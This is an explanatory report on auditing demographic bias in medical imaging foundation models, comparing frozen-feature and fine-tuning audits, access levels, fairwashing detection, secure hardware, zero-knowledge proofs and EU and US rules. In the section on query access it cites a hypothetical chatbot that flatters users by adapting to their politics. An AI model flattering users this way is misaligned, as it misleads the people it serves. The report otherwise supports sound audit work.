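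A bias audit is concerned less with the identity of individual patients than with the mix of groups. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that these attacks often mistake records that resemble a training record for training records themselves. They conclude that attacks can identify subpopulations that a model has memorised, but not reliably which records it learned from. Identifying subpopulations seems better suited to a bias audit, but an outsider doesn't know the error rates needed to turn the results into a count of patients.

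Suppose a membership inference attack correctly flags 30% of the images used in pretraining and wrongly flags 5% of those that weren't. In a public collection, it flags 15% of the images of Black patients. If m is the share of those patients' images that the developer used, then 0.30m + 0.05(1 − m) = 0.15, so m is 0.40. If the attack wrongly flags 10% of unused images in this group instead of 5%, m is 0.25. An auditor would therefore need both rates for every racial group before comparing them. Even then, the estimates would cover only images the auditor has, not private collections such as those behind Google's CXR Foundation.

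## How do frozen-feature audits compare with fine-tuning audits?

A bias that pretraining left in an encoder might never affect patients, even if an outsider could show that it exists. A hospital that fine-tunes the encoder changes its weights, which may remove the old bias or create a new one.

The two kinds of audit test different models. Let f₀ be the pretrained encoder, h the head and x a radiograph. A frozen-feature audit tests h(f₀(x)), where only h is trained. A fine-tuning audit tests h(f₁(x)), where f₁ is f₀ after further training on the hospital's images. Bias transfer is the persistence of a pretrained model's bias after the model is adapted to a new task. A frozen encoder keeps any bias in its features, so the auditor asks whether the new head's predictions reflect it. Fine-tuning can change that bias, so the auditor must also ask how much of it remains.

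### How a bias can survive training

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use a linear classifier to show why further training may leave a bias untouched. The classifier gives an image x the score σ(w · x). Training starts from the source weights, which pretraining produced, and adjusts them using labelled images from the new task, called the target data. For an image x_i with label y_i (1 for sick, 0 for healthy) and a step size η, one training step is

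w ← w − η (σ(w · x_i) − y_i) x_i.

The part in brackets is a single number, the classifier's error on that image, so each step adds some multiple of x_i to the weights. After any number of steps on n images,

w_final = w_source + c₁x₁ + … + c_n x_n,

where the c's are numbers that depend on the errors. Now take a direction v at right angles to every target image, so that v · x_i = 0 for all of them. Then

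v · w_final = v · w_source,

and the classifier responds to v exactly as it did before, however long the training lasts.

Suppose there are only two features. The first records cloudiness at the base of the lung, and the second records a metal marker that, in the source data, appeared mostly on images of sick patients. The source weights are (0.5, 1.5). The first target image is (2, 0) and comes from a healthy patient. Its total is 1, which gives a score of 0.73. With a step size of 0.5, the update subtracts 0.5 × 0.73 × (2, 0) = (0.73, 0), so the new weights are (−0.23, 1.5). Later target images will change the first weight, but the second will stay at 1.5 because no target image contains the marker. If the marker then appears on a radiograph that would otherwise have scored 0.50, the score rises to 0.82.

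The surviving direction can be a combination of features. For example, if two features had equal values in every target image, each training step would add the same amount to both weights, so the difference between the weights would never change.

The result depends on the target data leaving some direction unused. That is certain when there are fewer images than features, but 768 sufficiently varied images can cover all 768 dimensions of a RAD-DINO embedding. Many training recipes also include weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, including old weights that the data would otherwise leave unchanged. In a real encoder with many layers, the argument applies exactly only to the first layer, where the change to each unit's weights is a combination of the pixel patterns the unit receives.

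A frozen encoder can pass on a bias in another way, even though its new head is trained from scratch. Suppose the encoder returns a feature equal to cloudiness plus twice the marker. A head trained on images without markers will use this feature to detect cloudiness, and so will also respond to markers. Adding markers at random to the training images would penalise that response, but the head cannot subtract the marker unless another feature records it separately. Fine-tuning is less constrained because it can also change the feature itself.

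### Planted biases

Salman and colleagues tested real networks by planting a bias. They added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and pretrained networks on the altered collection. They then adapted the networks to other recognition tasks whose training images contained no squares, pasted the square onto test images, and counted how often a correct answer became wrong. Because the square can also cause errors by covering part of an object, they compared the results with those of networks pretrained on the unaltered photographs.

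In these early experiments, the planted bias transferred whether the team retrained only the last layer or every layer, though less with every layer retrained. The square's frequency in pretraining did not predict how strongly it affected the adapted networks, so a rare shortcut in a developer's data could matter as much as a common one.

The team then tried to remove the bias by adding the square at random to target images of every class. This worked when they fine-tuned all layers. When they froze the encoder, some of the bias remained, possibly because the encoder had merged the square with useful features.

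Biases that came from the choice of photographs, rather than from marks added to them, behaved similarly. The team pretrained networks to classify faces as old or young, using photographs in which most men were old and most women young. It then adapted the networks using only photographs of women, half of them old. The adapted networks still tended to classify men as old, whether or not the encoder was frozen. With a frozen encoder, the tendency persisted even after training on equal numbers of men and women in both age classes. Like the team when it used only photographs of women, a hospital with almost no patients from some group can't use its own data to correct how the encoder treats that group.

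### When new data overwrites the old bias

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) are more optimistic in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They trained one network to tell men from women in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and used it as a deliberately biased starting point. As controls, they trained three others to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned every layer of each network to recognise 11 other attributes, such as earrings or bags under the eyes, with 1,024 photographs per attribute. They measured bias as the difference in false positive rates between women and men.

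For 4 of the 11 attributes, the gender-trained network had a larger difference than any control. The inherited bias was more likely to show when the attribute was closely linked to gender in the fine-tuning data, and when the attribute was harder to recognise than gender.

As Wang and Russakovsky added fine-tuning data for two of the four attributes, the gender-trained network and a control became about equally biased, at around 512 photographs for earrings and 4,096 for bags under the eyes. Earrings were also among the four attributes with a larger difference at 1,024 photographs, so the 512 figure is rough. Changing the mix of photographs also reduced bias. In one case, raising women's share of the photographs that showed the attribute from 20% to 30% cut the bias almost in half without hurting performance.

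These numbers don't translate directly into numbers of patients. A random sample of 1,024 CheXpert radiographs would include about 72 from Black patients, and about 24 of those would have an effusion label. A hospital could have thousands of images and still have too few of the images needed to measure a particular gap.

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that their conclusions differ from those of Salman and colleagues because the earlier team froze layers. The yellow-square experiment supports this, since balanced data removed the bias only when every layer could change. But freezing can't be the whole explanation. Salman and colleagues also saw biases survive full fine-tuning when the target data lacked the relevant variation, as with the photographs of women only, whereas Wang and Russakovsky's data always included both sexes. Wang and Russakovsky also cite work by Kirichenko and colleagues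 in which retraining only the last layer helped networks overcome misleading correlations. In the comparable experiments, that team had about 130,000 CelebA photographs. Retraining only the head can apparently be enough if the frozen encoder's features keep the attribute separate from the task and the head is trained on many examples.

Freezing a model's encoder doesn't reliably preserve a developer's efforts to remove bias, according to Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They reduced bias in language models that detect hateful or abusive text, then adapted the models to new datasets with the encoder either frozen or trainable. In one case, freezing the encoder instead of training it lowered a measure of unequal false alarms for text that mentions particular groups from 42.7 to 37.7. In the reverse transfer,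 freezing raised the measure from 18.0 to 25.0. In the third case, the frozen model correctly left 65% of a set of presumably harmless tweets in African American English unflagged, compared with 81% for the fine-tuned model. The frozen models were also less accurate in all three cases. The team suggests that a frozen encoder has less capacity to adapt, so the classifier relies on simple but misleading cues.

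### Direct medical comparisons

Few medical studies report subgroup gaps for the same encoder both frozen and fully fine-tuned. *FairTune* (Dutt, Bohdal and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct comparison. It covers 14 combinations of a dataset and a patient attribute, across skin, eye, brain, heart and chest images, each starting from the same network pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC of the worst-served group and its gap from the best-served group.

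| Dataset and attribute | Worst group, frozen | Worst group, fine-tuned | Gap, frozen | Gap, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, age | 0.773 | 0.823 | 0.048 | 0.059 |
| CheXpert, sex | 0.807 | 0.841 | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| Harvard-GF3300 (glaucoma), race | 0.801 | 0.727 | 0.046 | 0.073 |
| PAPILA (glaucoma), age | 0.607 | 0.812 | 0.290 | 0.065 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.734 | 0.767 | 0.071 | 0.046 |

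The average gap was about a third smaller with fine-tuning, largely because of two entries from PAPILA, a small collection of eye images. Without them, the average gap is 0.051 for the frozen encoder and 0.049 for the fine-tuned one. The frozen encoder had the larger gap in six of the 14 comparisons and the smaller gap in seven, with one tie. Fine-tuning affected accuracy more consistently. It gave the worst-served group a higher AUROC in 11 comparisons, and the three exceptions all came from Harvard-GF3300.

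This comparison is weak evidence about medical foundation models because the starting network was trained only on everyday photographs. The published gaps also have no confidence intervals, and the comparison used AUROC, which doesn't show how many patients each system would miss at a shared threshold.

Dutt and colleagues also describe how fine-tuning can create a gap by itself. A large network can fit its training images perfectly, so it looks completely fair because it makes no errors in any group. A gap then appears on new patients if what the network learned about one group generalises less well. An auditor who finds a gap after fine-tuning therefore can't assume that it came from the encoder. To reduce such gaps, the team proposes searching for the parts of the network that should stay frozen and choosing the combination that works best for the worst-served group in a validation set.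 This reduced the average gap to 0.036 and raised the worst group's average AUROC to 0.831.

Other studies compare freezing with a lighter kind of fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights in place and trains small matrices whose product is added to them, so the encoder's output changes although few numbers do. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *FairMedFM*, a benchmark of 20 models on 17 datasets, compared linear heads with LoRA on chest, skin and eye images:

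| Adaptation | AUROC, women | AUROC, men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head on a frozen encoder | 0.755 | 0.760 | 0.005 |
| LoRA | 0.833 | 0.813 | 0.020 |

The gap almost quadrupled, yet both sexes got much better results.

The small gap for the frozen encoders may be misleading. It is the difference between women's and men's averages over the three datasets, so a gap favouring women in one dataset can cancel one favouring men in another. The benchmark's other results suggest this could have happened, because models tended to do better for women on MIMIC-CXR and for men on the eye dataset. A measure based on true and false positive rates hardly differed between the two methods.

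*Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (Sun, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compared the accuracy of linear heads, small neural-network heads, LoRA and full fine-tuning on models trained on images paired with text. It reported fairness only before any further training and after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning made one model, GLoRIA, fairer and the others generally less fair. For MedCLIP, the average difference in error rates between the sexes rose from 2.3% to 6.8%.

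The study doesn't show how a frozen encoder with a trained head would have performed. Its test set was also small, a fifth of about 1,200 images, or about 120 per sex. At 60% accuracy, a difference between the sexes would have to exceed about 12 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The team lacked the hardware to fine-tune the original CLIP model's encoder and substituted a different network, so the "before" and "after" results for CLIP come from different models.

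### Frozen encoders with larger adapters

The results of a frozen-feature audit can also depend on which adapter the auditor trains on top of the encoder. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of adapter on frozen RAD-DINO, using 332,249 MIMIC-CXR images and eight labels. The simplest was a linear head for each label. The other two were a small neural network with 0.6 million trainable weights and an attention-pooling adapter with 37.8 million, which combined information from four of the encoder's layers and from every part of the image.

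| AUROC | Linear head | Neural network | Attention pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.908 | 0.919 | 0.944 |
| Pneumonia | 0.791 | 0.812 | 0.855 |
| Probe for Black patients | 0.893 | 0.809 | 0.946 |
| Probe for Asian patients | 0.876 | 0.771 | 0.943 |

Attention pooling gave the best disease detection and exposed the most information about race, but the subgroup gaps did not follow the same ranking. For example, attention pooling narrowed the racial gap in AUROC for lung lesions but tended to widen it for pneumonia. Race probes performed worst when only early layers were pooled, yet some of the largest gaps appeared in that setting.

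The increase in race information is partly due to a stronger probe. For the first two adapters, the team fitted a linear probe to a fixed list of numbers. For attention pooling, they also trained new components used to select which parts of the image to read. The neural network result is more informative because the neural network and the linear head were both tested with the standard probe. Training the neural network to detect disease removed some of the race information, even though RAD-DINO never changed.

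The study is also limited because RAD-DINO's training data included MIMIC-CXR, which supplied the test images, and because the team measured gaps only by AUROC. But it shows that calling an audit "frozen" doesn't describe it fully. Attention pooling needs the encoder's inner layers, so an auditor who receives only the final embedding can't build it. A company with fuller access could, and its product might have different gaps from the ones the auditor measured.

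### Accuracy at other hospitals

Fine-tuning often improves accuracy at the hospital that supplied the training data, but this gain may not carry over to other hospitals. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies, 473 of which included a controlled comparison, and found no consistent ranking of frozen encoders, partial updates and full fine-tuning.

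Enda and colleagues classified brain tumours from tissue images. A fully fine-tuned encoder and a frozen one did about equally well on local patients, but a linear head on the frozen encoder did better on patients from elsewhere. Pai and colleagues found that fully fine-tuning a CT encoder worked slightly better than freezing it when they used all the labelled data (a balanced accuracy of 0.804 against 0.779), but the fine-tuned encoder's performance fell more steeply as they removed labels.

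In a review of 705 studies, only 173 (24.5%) had confirmed validation on independent, external patients. The review covers accuracy and validation rather than subgroup gaps, but the lack of external validation is likely to be at least as serious a problem for gaps, because estimates of them depend on fewer patients. If a fine-tuning audit finds equal results across groups at one hospital, that may be partly because the encoder has adapted to that hospital's scanners and patients.

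### The two audits side by side

| | Frozen-feature audit | Fine-tuning audit |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Embeddings, plus images with diagnoses and demographics | The same patient data, plus the weights or a fine-tuning service |
| Cost | Low. The auditor computes each embedding once and can then train hundreds of heads | Higher. Every run passes the images through the encoder many times |
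| Reproducibility | High if others can get the same embeddings, but the developer may replace the encoder | Depends on the random seed, learning rate and software. Publishing the tuned weights helps, if the licence allows it |
| A gap means | Heads of this kind serve a group less well on these patients. Fine-tuning might reduce the gap | This adapted system serves a group less well. The gap may be inherited or new |
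| No gap means | The tested heads showed no gap. Other heads, or a fine-tuned encoder, still might | This recipe worked with these data. A user with fewer images might still see a gap |
| Deployment it represents | Products built on an embedding service, and hospitals with few labelled images | Products whose makers retrain the encoder on a large labelled collection |

Either "no gap" result also needs enough patients to rule out a gap that would matter.

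Dutt and colleagues report that fine-tuning on a set of skin photographs took about one hour on a graphics processor for a single run, 14 hours when they also searched for good settings, and 48 hours for their full method. Askari and Golnari, by contrast, could train 200 heads at a time for their privacy tests because the embeddings never changed. They caution that nobody has yet tested whether their findings, including the smaller age gaps after erasing demographic information, hold for models fine-tuned from end to end. Fine-tuning could undo the erasure because the encoder can learn the information again.

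An auditor should choose the method that matches how people will use the model. If a company sells a product built on frozen embeddings, it can't excuse a demographic gap by saying that fine-tuning would have removed it. If a hospital has fine-tuned its encoder on 100,000 radiographs, a gap in the frozen version is a reason to test the hospital's system but doesn't show that the system has the same gap.

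### Designing a fair comparison

To learn what fine-tuning does to a gap, an auditor has to hold everything else constant. The frozen and fine-tuned versions should start from the same release of the encoder and use the same training, validation and test patients, the same labels and the same type of head. The auditor should also put equal effort into tuning the hyperparameters of each. Dutt and colleagues, for example, chose the learning rate for every method by the same criterion, the AUROC of the worst-served group in the validation set.

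Adding a second encoder makes the comparison more useful. The invented gaps below are for a closed medical encoder and a general-purpose one, each tested with frozen features and with fine-tuning.

| Encoder | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Closed medical encoder | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| General-purpose encoder | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Difference | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Here, fine-tuning removed most of the closed encoder's extra gap. If both fine-tuned gaps had been 0.10 instead, the training data or the fine-tuning method would be the more likely cause. The audit of Google's encoder compared a frozen encoder with a fine-tuned baseline, so it filled in only the top left and bottom right cells.

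The threshold rule needs particular care because Lotfinia and colleagues found that racial gaps in chest X-ray models appear mainly in the false positive rate at a shared threshold. Suppose scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and both versions of a model score group B an average of 0.5 lower than group A. Sick patients score an average of 1.5 higher than healthy ones with the frozen encoder and 2.5 higher with the fine-tuned one. The auditor sets the threshold for each version to detect 80% of sick patients in group A.

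| Version | Sensitivity, A | Sensitivity, B | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Both versions miss 37 of every 100 sick patients in group B and 20 of every 100 in group A. The gap in false positive rates falls from 13 percentage points to 3, which on its own would look like a large gain in fairness. Fine-tuning made the model more accurate but did not change the difference between the groups' scores. The auditor should therefore fix one threshold rule in advance and report both error rates, along with the results for the worst-served group.

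The auditor should also train each version with several random seeds, to see how much of a difference is due to chance. The auditor can calculate a confidence interval for the change in the gap by repeatedly resampling patients and scoring both versions on each sample. Using the same patients for both versions cancels some of the random error.

The auditor should also repeat the comparison with different amounts of training data, for example 500, 5,000 and 50,000 images. Wang and Russakovsky's results suggest that an inherited bias may be visible with 500 images and gone with 50,000.

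### Fine-tuning through a vendor's interface

A developer can offer fine-tuning as a service without releasing the weights. The auditor uploads labelled images, the developer trains a private copy of the model on them, and the auditor sends test images to that copy. The auditor can then run some of the missing experiments, such as checking whether a gap shrinks as the training set grows or whether including more patients from the worst-served group helps. If the service also returns embeddings from the tuned copy, the auditor can compare probes before and after fine-tuning.

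The main difficulty with a fine-tuning audit is that the auditor may not know what the service changed. It might update every weight, use LoRA or train only a new head. If a gap between groups remains after fine-tuning, the bias may be hard to overwrite, or the service may have barely changed the encoder. The developer may also choose the learning rate, stop training early or add its own images.

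Training on random labels can help auditors determine whether a fine-tuning service updates more than a linear head. A linear head with 768 features can usually fit random yes-or-no labels on at most about 1,500 images. If the tuned copy reproduces random labels on 5,000 training images, the service must have trained more than a linear head on those features. If the copy fails to reproduce them, the result is harder to interpret, because the service might have stopped training early.

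Privacy rules can be an obstacle here too, since the hospital has to upload diagnoses as well as images. The auditor also can't publish the tuned copy, so others can repeat the experiment only while the developer keeps offering the same base model and training method.

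## What further access would let outsiders establish more?

Researchers disagree about how much access an auditor needs, and every form of access raises the problem of trusting what the developer provides.

### The argument over query access

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only send queries can't carry out a rigorous audit. The auditor can test only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the results depend on which ones they choose. They also can't study parts of the system separately, such as an encoder or the filter that screens answers. When they find a fault, they learn little about how to fix it. An auditor with the weights can fine-tune the model, search systematically for inputs on which it fails, and examine its internal features. Training data and documentation help auditors trace faults to the developer's decisions.

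One of their examples is a chatbot that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. They argue that if no classifier could tell from the chatbot's internal features whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence of even-handedness than sample conversations. The same reasoning could apply to race in a radiograph, but it is of limited use there because probes can miss information, and the chest X-ray encoders that researchers have probed do contain demographic information. For auditing bias in medical models, access to the weights is more useful because it lets outsiders fine-tune the model and test the head that a product uses.

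Cen and Alur compare how firmly an auditor can attribute evidence to the system people will use, given access to the training data, the training procedure, the untrained architecture or the trained model. Developers can produce many different models from the same data, procedure or architecture, so an auditor needs access to the trained model to establish how it behaves. Cen and Alur therefore consider query access the necessary minimum. Query access also exposes few secrets, and auditors can use the same test after a developer redesigns the system.

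They do see some value in the rest. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's ranking algorithm gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes, which amplified emotional content. An auditor who saw that rule could have questioned it early, even without knowing exactly what the finished system would do.

The two positions differ mainly in how much access to ask for. Cen and Alur accept that query access is not always enough, and they cite Casper and colleagues when they concede that fuller access can reveal more about how to correct a fault. But they consider access to the whole training pipeline often unnecessary and would add only what a specific question requires. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever an audit calls for more scrutiny, and they want documents and data in addition to tests of the model. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators still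 get only query access.

Cen and Alur add that a developer's willingness to share evidence depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a regulator tolerates a gap in sensitivity of up to 5 percentage points. An auditor tests 100 sick patients from each of two groups and measures a sensitivity of 0.80 in both. The 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −9 to 9 points, which is too wide to show whether the gap is within the limit. If the auditor has to prove that the model is unfair, the model passes and the developer has no reason to provide more data. If the developer has to prove that the model is fair, the model fails, but it would pass if 1,000 sick patients per group gave the same result, because the interval would shrink to about 3 points either way. The developer would therefore have a reason to provide more data.

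### Disclosures short of the weights

Developers could support most of the missing tests without publishing weights.

| Disclosure | What it would help settle | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings from every layer | Whether the encoder contains an attribute, and whether heads that use its inner layers depend on it | Whether pretraining caused any resulting gap |
| Remote fine-tuning | Whether a gap survives adaptation | Where the gap came from |
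| Demographic counts and source hospitals | Whether the pretraining data had few patients from some group | Whether that caused a gap |
| Searchable list of pretraining images | Whether the encoder had already seen the test images | Who the other patients in the data were |
| Paired checkpoints | Whether one change in pretraining alters a gap | Whether other changes would matter too |
| Auditor code run on the developer's servers | Potentially any claim, depending on what the code can read | Whether it ran on the real model and data |

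**Embeddings from every layer.** These would let outsiders build and test adapters that combine several layers, as companies with full access already can.

Auditors would learn more from a remote fine-tuning service if the developer disclosed which weights the service updates. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classifies fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues reserve it for higher levels of access. An access agreement should therefore list the permitted operations rather than rely on labels such as "grey-box".

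**Demographic counts.** Google could publish the number of patients by sex and age for the two private datasets behind CXR Foundation. Counts by race may be impossible if the hospitals never recorded it. Of 24 large medical image datasets listed by Queiroz and colleagues, 12 report no demographics and only four report race. If Google named the source hospitals, an auditor could still look up the demographics of the local population. Counts of each diagnosis within each group would be more useful than totals, because a well-represented group can still have few images of a particular disease. But counts can't show that a shortage of data caused a performance gap. When Lotfinia and colleagues balanced their pretraining data by race, most gaps did not change significantly.

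**A searchable image list.** Microsoft's published list of RAD-DINO's pretraining images allowed Lotfinia and colleagues to find the overlap with their test images. If the pretraining images are private, a developer could offer a search. The auditor would convert each test image into a short code on their own computer, and the developer would look for matching codes in the pretraining data. Resizing or compressing an image must not change its code much. The developer should limit the search to institutions that already hold the images, because a match reveals that a patient's scan was in the data.

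**Paired checkpoints.** A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. Casper and colleagues suggest giving auditors the old and new weights when a developer has tried to fix a flaw. To study pretraining, a developer could train two encoders that differ in one respect, such as having one hospital's images replaced with the same number from elsewhere, and give auditors embeddings from both. Short of letting auditors run their own code, no other disclosure directly provides the missing comparison. The developer would need to train each version with several random seeds, which is expensive. Smaller encoders would reduce the cost, but their demographic gaps might differ from those of the full-sized model.

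**Auditor code on the developer's servers.** Casper and colleagues describe a proposal in which auditors first get full access to a mock model and mock data. They write and debug their tests there, then submit the code to run on the real model and data. The code could count patients, erase an attribute or fine-tune the encoder, and return only the results. Some results could still leak the model, since someone might be able to reconstruct the weights from the products of weights and activations. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests.

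Auditors could also work at the developer's offices. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear oversight, where the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. On-site work may suit a regulator better than academics, who usually want other groups to be able to repeat their tests.

### Is the audited model the real one?

A developer could connect auditors to a fair model while hospitals use a different one, which researchers call fairwashing. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that auditors who rely only on the developer's audit interface can't detect the switch if the model they are shown passes the fairness test. More queries don't help, so auditors need a second source that the developer doesn't control. In a test on census data, the paper's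 method detected manipulation 70% of the time by cross-checking 127 of 750 queries against such a source.

A hospital that already uses a diagnostic product can test whether the audit interface runs the same system. It can send the interface radiographs that the product has already read and compare the answers with its stored results. If the product always gives the same answer to the same image, a single mismatch proves that the two systems differ. If the developer had changed 5% of the answers, there would be only about a 5% chance of finding no mismatch in 60 random comparisons (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05).

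Harmless differences make this harder. Suppose the product reports a finding as present or absent, image compression alone flips 5% of the answers, and the developer has altered 10%. The expected mismatch rate is

0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.14,

or 28 mismatches in 200 comparisons, instead of 10 from compression alone. The auditor has to measure the 5% independently. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a developer who could influence that figure could use it to hide the manipulation. The hospital also needs to record the product's version, because an ordinary update can cause mismatches too.

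A developer could also switch models after the audit, and repeating the auditor's queries may not reveal the switch. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) considers a replacement that gives the same answers as the original on the audited inputs but different answers on others.

A version commitment makes it harder for a developer to hide a switch to a different version of the model. Before the audit, the developer publishes a short fingerprint computed from the model's weights. With a suitable method, nobody can recover the weights from the fingerprint, and the developer can't find other weights that match it. A regulator with access to the weights could later check them against the fingerprint. But the fingerprint alone doesn't prove that a particular answer came from those weights.

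Secure hardware can provide that link. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's operator can't read. The developer loads the encrypted model and the auditor loads the encrypted tests. The hardware then signs a statement that ties the results to the model's fingerprint, and users can later check that their answers come from the same model.

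Their prototype ran a compressed language model with eight billion parameters. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 for a less compressed version on an ordinary graphics processor. The team expects newer hardware to reduce this to as little as five times the normal cost. Chest X-ray encoders are usually much smaller, so cost should be less of an obstacle. Everyone still has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and a security flaw could expose both the weights and the test data.

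A developer could still tune the real model to a test it knows in advance. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a certificate based on such a test may not hold on fresh data, so the developer should commit to the model before the auditor chooses new test data.

However, test sets are hard to keep secret. Once an auditor sends radiographs to an ordinary interface, the developer can store them, so the next audit needs images from new patients. In the CheXpert data used to audit Google's encoder, 7% of images came from Black patients, and a third of those had an effusion label. At those proportions, an auditor would need about 8,700 new radiographs to get 200 images of Black patients with an effusion.

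### Proving fairness without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince others that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. For example, a developer could prove that the model with a published fingerprint has a gap below 0.05.

Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) built an early system of this kind, *FairProof*, which worked on a network with 130 parameters. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) used *FairZK* to produce a fairness proof for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. They calculated an upper limit on the gap from the weights and summary information about the groups, such as the difference in their average value for each input. This took less computation than proving every prediction separately.

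That speed does not make the method ready for radiographs. *FairZK* covers fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the previous one, whereas image encoders usually have other designs. For a radiograph, the inputs are pixels, and a group's average pixel values reveal little about how its patients' diseases look. The main fairness measure is also a poor fit for diagnosis. It is statistical parity, the difference between the shares of each group that the model flags:

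Δ = |P(flagged | group A) − P(flagged | group B)|.

If 40% of men and 30% of women have a disease, a perfect detector has a Δ of 0.10. A worse detector that also flagged enough healthy women would have a Δ of 0. Zhang and colleagues say their method can be extended to compare sensitivity instead.

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for proving robustness and fairness. For networks of more than 2.9 million parameters, it takes five minutes to prove local robustness, meaning that small changes to a particular input can't change the prediction. A proof of local robustness doesn't show that two patient groups have equal error rates.

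In the system described in *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024), the developer commits to a model and a dataset, then proves that the model meets a fairness measure on that dataset. The proof doesn't show that the dataset resembles a hospital's patients. Proofs of individual predictions are more flexible, because an auditor can use them to check any error rate on any test set.

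The main obstacle is computing time. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report that proving one forward pass (one run of an input through the network) takes about 13 minutes for a language model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, 1,000 passes would take about nine days on one graphics processor, and a single answer can require many passes. Proving one step of low-rank fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as running the step.

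An auditor can also check a developer's claimed statistics without running the model on every patient. According to *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026), to detect an error of size g, the auditor still needs a number of patients proportional to 1/g², but only has to run the model on a number proportional to 1/g. The developer runs it on the rest. For an error of 5 percentage points, and ignoring constant factors, the auditor needs 400 patients and runs the model on 20 of them. This saves computing time, but it doesn't help an auditor who has too few patients from a small group.

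Other systems aim to verify training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its training data and weights and proves that the training produced those weights. Auditors can later request calculations on the hidden data, which could include a count of patients by race. Longer training requires more computation to prove, so *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves only that a finished model reaches a claimed level of performance. This takes less computation but doesn't establish how the developer trained the model. No proof can show that a hospital recorded its patients' race or diagnoses correctly.

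### What the reasons for secrecy cover

Developers cite patient privacy, security and commercial secrecy as their main reasons for withholding information. All three apply more strongly to weights than to summary statistics.

Weights can reveal information about the patients in the training data. Zhong and colleagues say that American privacy law may therefore prevent a hospital from releasing a clinical model's weights. It is uncertain how much a particular encoder reveals, as the mixed results of membership inference attacks suggest. Google released CXR Foundation's weights even though the model's training data is private. A table carries little risk if each cell contains thousands of patients. A cell with one 95-year-old from a named small hospital could identify that patient, but the developer can merge or omit small cells.

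Security is also mainly a reason to withhold weights, because attackers who have them can search more efficiently for inputs that make the model fail. Embeddings carry some risk too, since a competitor could collect enough of them to train an imitation, but demographic counts wouldn't help anyone do either.

Commercial secrecy covers both model weights and training methods, and Cen and Alur consider the methods arguably a developer's most valuable intellectual property. Yet Epic published its training procedure in detail while restricting access to the model. A developer may have a legitimate reason to give only the region and type of its source hospitals, since naming them might reveal business partners or breach a contract. But knowing that 7% of an encoder's images came from Black patients wouldn't let a competitor rebuild it.

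Casper and colleagues point out that developers may also withhold access because an audit can expose poor performance or careless risk management, which may damage their reputation or lead to legal liability. This concern applies to summary statistics as much as to weights, but the chance of exposing such problems is a reason for outsiders to want the information.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats most AI in medical devices as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias, keep technical documentation and, where appropriate, tell users how the systems perform for particular groups. Authorities can inspect the documentation and the training data. A company that supplies a component, such as an encoder, generally has to give the device's maker the information the maker needs to comply.

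These duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. For AI in medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to another firm, Cobalt. Systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design later changes substantially, and the regulation doesn't define "substantially". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the regulation widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This could help with audits where it has been unclear whether patients' race may be used, but it doesn't require developers to share anything.

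The rules could still change before 2028. The trade association MedTech Europe (2026) wanted the AI requirements built into existing medical-device law and objected when the final deal kept medical technology under the AI Act's high-risk rules. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to make device law the main framework for these products.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration reviews AI products that count as medical devices. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency recommended that manufacturers describe the demographics of their data and report performance by patient group. Guidance isn't binding, and manufacturers send this information to the agency rather than to outside researchers.

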